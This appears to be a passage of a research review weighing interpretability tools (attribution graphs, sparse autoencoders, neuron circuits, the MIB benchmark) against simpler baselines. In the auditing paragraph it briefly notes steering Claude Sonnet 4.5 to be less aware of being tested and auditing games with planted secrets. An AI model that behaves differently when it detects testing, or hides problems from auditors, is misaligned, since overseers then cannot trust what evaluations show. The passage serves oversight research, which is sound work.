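Their other well-known example is a rhyming couplet. The first line ends in "grab it" and Haiku ends the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line that ended naturally in "habit", while the same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

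### What the interventions establish

The interventions take place in the original model, so they are evidence about Haiku itself and not only about the replacement model. They are also more specific than a test of whether something breaks, because a random disturbance could easily stop a model from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it say "Sacramento". The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects, which limits how far they could fit their interpretation to the results.

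Ameisen and colleagues typically chose where to intervene by trying several layers and reporting the one with the largest effect. Some agreement between the attribution graph and the experiment is automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at values the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

Across many pairs of latents, the influence computed from a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the upstream latent. Predictions were reasonable one layer after an intervention, but errors grew considerably over later layers. Graphs are therefore better evidence for a mechanism's broad outline than for its details.

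A confirmed mechanism may not be the only one. The Dallas graph, for example, includes direct connections from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. Each graph also describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits, the sets of model parts responsible for a behaviour, for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, disabling a circuit made of whole MLPs and attention heads did more damage than disabling a random set of the same size. But disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one way of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A random control can therefore be too easy a test, because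 parts that every task needs will pass it.

Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite fault. They were specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from sparse latents are no better. This is a reason not to treat one graph as an explanation of how a model handles a whole task, but it doesn't undermine the Dallas experiments, which changed particular steps for a particular prompt.

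### Whether a mechanism needs a baseline

Marks's requirement applies to goals that people can state without mentioning interpretability, and "find the steps by which the model reached this answer" isn't one of them. If the claim is only that Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer Austin, the interventions are the right test, and beating a prompt would add nothing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a similar approach in later work by Hanna and Ameisen. To conclude that a model plans its rhymes, they require a latent to predict the word before it appears and to affect whether it appears.

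Supporters also recommend graphs built from sparse latents as a way to find mechanisms, but there are competing methods for this.

The baseline that needs the least compute is an attribution graph built from the model's own neurons, which requires no transcoder. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons, with every weakly active one set to zero, against latents from cross-layer transcoders and from transcoders trained separately for each layer. The cross-layer latents scored best on all their measures, and the per-layer latents came second. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless say that neurons could be used in the rest of the method and still give useful insights.

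Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, objected that this left out the simplest test, running the tracing method on all the neurons. They also thought that earlier comparisons had often used the wrong part of the MLP. An MLP expands its input into a long list of neuron activations, then mixes these into a shorter output. Researchers had often compared SAEs with the coordinates of that output, which have no particular meaning. The probing studies had a similar weak baseline, which took the maximum of each raw activation coordinate.

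Arora and colleagues tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Let $m$ be the strength of the model's preference for the right verb. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the preference when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when the whole model is fixed this way. If the full model's preference is 4, $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 and $m(C)$ is 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

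Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundredth the size of circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better way to score each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching SAEs. The researchers then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues reported, and changing any one of five of the groups changed the model's answer.

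Sparse latents are therefore not necessary for finding the Texas step. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for, which is easier than discovering them. They also compared neurons with ordinary SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It is still unclear whether transcoders save researchers enough time to justify training them.

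The other alternative is what Lindsey and colleagues call "guess and probe". For example, a researcher who suspects that a model plans its rhymes can train a linear probe at the line break to predict the final word. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, but they expect that thinking of the hypothesis will often be the hardest part. They report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours.

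A comparison would make sense for these claims about discovery and speed, but Lindsey and colleagues say they made no blinded comparison and registered no hypotheses in advance. They believe the graphs revealed things they wouldn't have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. The rhyming result supports it, since it contradicted what they expected. But earlier researchers had found signs of planning in language models, so someone else might have thought to probe for it. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

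Attribution graphs can also be tested on a task that people can score. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of these graphs to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning are wrong. A linear probe on the same activations is an obvious baseline for this downstream task.

### Proteins, preferences and new models

The table lists the other uses alongside the two claims about graphs.

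| Use | Simple alternative | What the researchers checked | Test against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mechanisms with graphs | Guess a mechanism and probe for it | Effects of changing latents in the real model | No blinded comparison, by the researchers' own account |
| Building graphs from sparse latents | Build them from neurons | Size and faithfulness of circuits | Neurons matched SAEs on verb agreement |
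| Explaining protein properties | Linear probe on raw activations | Whether latents predict the property | None mentioned by Peng and colleagues |
| Explaining human preferences | Language model shown preferred and rejected answers | Whether latents predict people's choices | None mentioned by Peng and colleagues |
| Comparing two model versions | Summary written by a language model | Whether the difference is real | About equal in earlier tests |
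| Auditing a model before release | Black-box audit | Effects of changing the model's activations | Only in auditing games |

Peng and colleagues describe the protein, preference and model-version studies in a sentence or two each and mention no rival methods. The original papers may still include tests of some.

Adams and others trained SAEs on protein language models, which read amino acid sequences instead of words. Some latents predicted properties such as thermostability, or how well a protein withstands heat. The obvious baseline for predicting thermostability is a probe on the model's raw activations, and the results on text suggest that it would be hard to beat. A probe is less useful for learning which parts of a protein make it stable, because its weights are hard to interpret. Describing the model's raw units, as Movva and colleagues did with embedding coordinates, would be a fairer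 baseline for that purpose.

Checking such a hypothesis also takes more work in biology. A language model can label thousands of headlines for protest in minutes, but to test whether a pattern stabilises a protein, someone probably has to make the protein and heat it. A method that produces many false leads therefore creates much more work for a biologist than for someone studying headlines. Peng and colleagues also consider similar work on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, promising, and cite it to support their repurposing claim.

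Preference data are closer to the earlier experiments. Developers collect pairs of chatbot answers, ask people which is better, and train models on the choices. Movva and others found that in some of these data, people chose toxic answers unusually often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. This is useful to developers whichever tool finds it. The task has the same form as predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks, so researchers could reuse the competing methods from the HypotheSAEs study with little change. The SAE's better results on headlines are a reason for optimism, but it still needs to be tested against those methods on preference data.

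A baseline comparison already exists for finding differences between model versions. Tjuatja and Neubig used an SAE to find that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, is better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Kempf and colleagues tested this kind of dataset diffing between two models and found that a language model did about as well as an SAE. SAEs tended to pick up fine details in those tests, so an SAE may still be the better choice for finding something like an odd spelling.

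Audits before release are hardest to judge because nobody knows what hidden problems a new model has. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested, the change in its behaviour could show that the steering vector had an effect, but not that an auditor needed the vector. The available comparisons come from games with planted secrets, where black-box tools mostly did better. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method could catch some problems by luck in such audits, but that finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

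### Why comparisons are missing

In most of these cases there is no known right answer. Researchers can score a detector against labels, but they have no list of the steps Haiku actually takes. Lindsey and colleagues argue that qualitative investigations are the best judge of a method, just as a microscope's value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. The analogy is reasonable, but people could see that the naked eye couldn't do a microscope's job. It is much less obvious what a researcher with neurons and a few good guesses would miss without attribution graphs.

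Researchers also disagree about which baseline to use. Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons above a threshold, Arora and colleagues chose all neurons, and a sceptic might choose a person with a probe. The answer to whether transcoders help differs with each baseline.

A proper test would also take a lot of work. Suppose that graphs explain 25% of prompts and a rival method explains a hypothetical 15%. A study would need about 250 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold. At two hours per prompt, that is 1,000 hours of skilled work, not counting any experiments to check which explanations are right. Testing both methods on the same prompts would probably reduce the number of prompts needed, but different people would then have to use each method, so that nobody learned the answer from the other one.

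Incentives probably also matter. A team that has trained 30 million latents has little to gain from showing that neurons would have been enough, and a striking example attracts more attention than a tie with a baseline. Outsiders have been able to run such tests since May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of popular open models. Arora and colleagues' work shows that outsiders are willing to look for a stronger baseline.

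### A shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to fix some of these problems with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They argue that researchers usually compare new methods with old ones using improvised measures, which makes it hard to know whether the field is progressing. Their benchmark sets the models, tasks and measures in advance. It also has public leaderboards, and a private test set that keeps researchers from tuning a method to the test answers.

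The tasks are working out who received an object in a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits. Because the right size for a circuit is arbitrary, Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness at many sizes $k$, measured as a share of the model's connections, and add up the distance from a perfect score:

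$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\right| dk$$

A score of 0 is best. Randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7, while the best methods scored below 0.05 on the easier tasks. On the hardest science questions, the best score was 0.18.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so the right answer was available. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking real connections above false ones. The best method scored 0.81 and random guessing scored 0.44. A slow method that tests every connection separately scored 0.28, although it had been the best at finding one circuit in GPT-2. The researchers think its score may be low because they could run it on only a few examples, and because the effect of removing several connections together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

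The other track, which tests SAEs, measures whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate value, such as the carried one in 17 + 25. The researchers run the model on 30 + 47, which involves no carrying, and copy the values of the units that supposedly hold the carry into the run on 17 + 25. If those units do hold it, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method's score is the share of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

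The table gives some of the scores for Gemma 2 2B, as percentages averaged over layers. "Neurons" here means the coordinates of the activation vector. For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, the researchers trained a filter to choose the most useful units. Distributed alignment search instead learns new directions from examples.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Letter of the right answer | Carried one | A city's continent | A city's language |
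|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 88 | 31 | 75 | 63 |
| Neurons | 63 | 82 | 33 | 63 | 53 |
| Principal components | 64 | 78 | 33 | 63 | 52 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 70 | 32 | 64 | 52 |
| Whole activation vector | 43 | 63 | 30 | 48 | 46 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons. Their figures for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B allow 16 comparisons between latents and neurons. Averaged over layers, the latents scored lower in 14, tied in one and scored higher in one, by a single point. Judged by each method's best layer, the latents scored higher in four and tied in one. In Gemma, every method scored at chance at finding the carried 1.

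This is strong evidence against using SAE latents to locate a value that somebody has already named, but weaker evidence about using them for discovery. Each benchmark task starts from a person's hypothesis about the algorithm and tests how well a method finds the parts of that algorithm, so a method that revealed an unexpected algorithm would get no credit for it.

The benchmark does, however, cover a gap in attribution graphs. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they can't explain how a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show why the model preferred 1945 to the other years. Distributed alignment search did well on a closely related task in the benchmark, finding where a model stores the position of the right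 answer. A simpler method can therefore sometimes explain a step that a graph leaves out, but this one relied on people to supply the hypothesis it tested.
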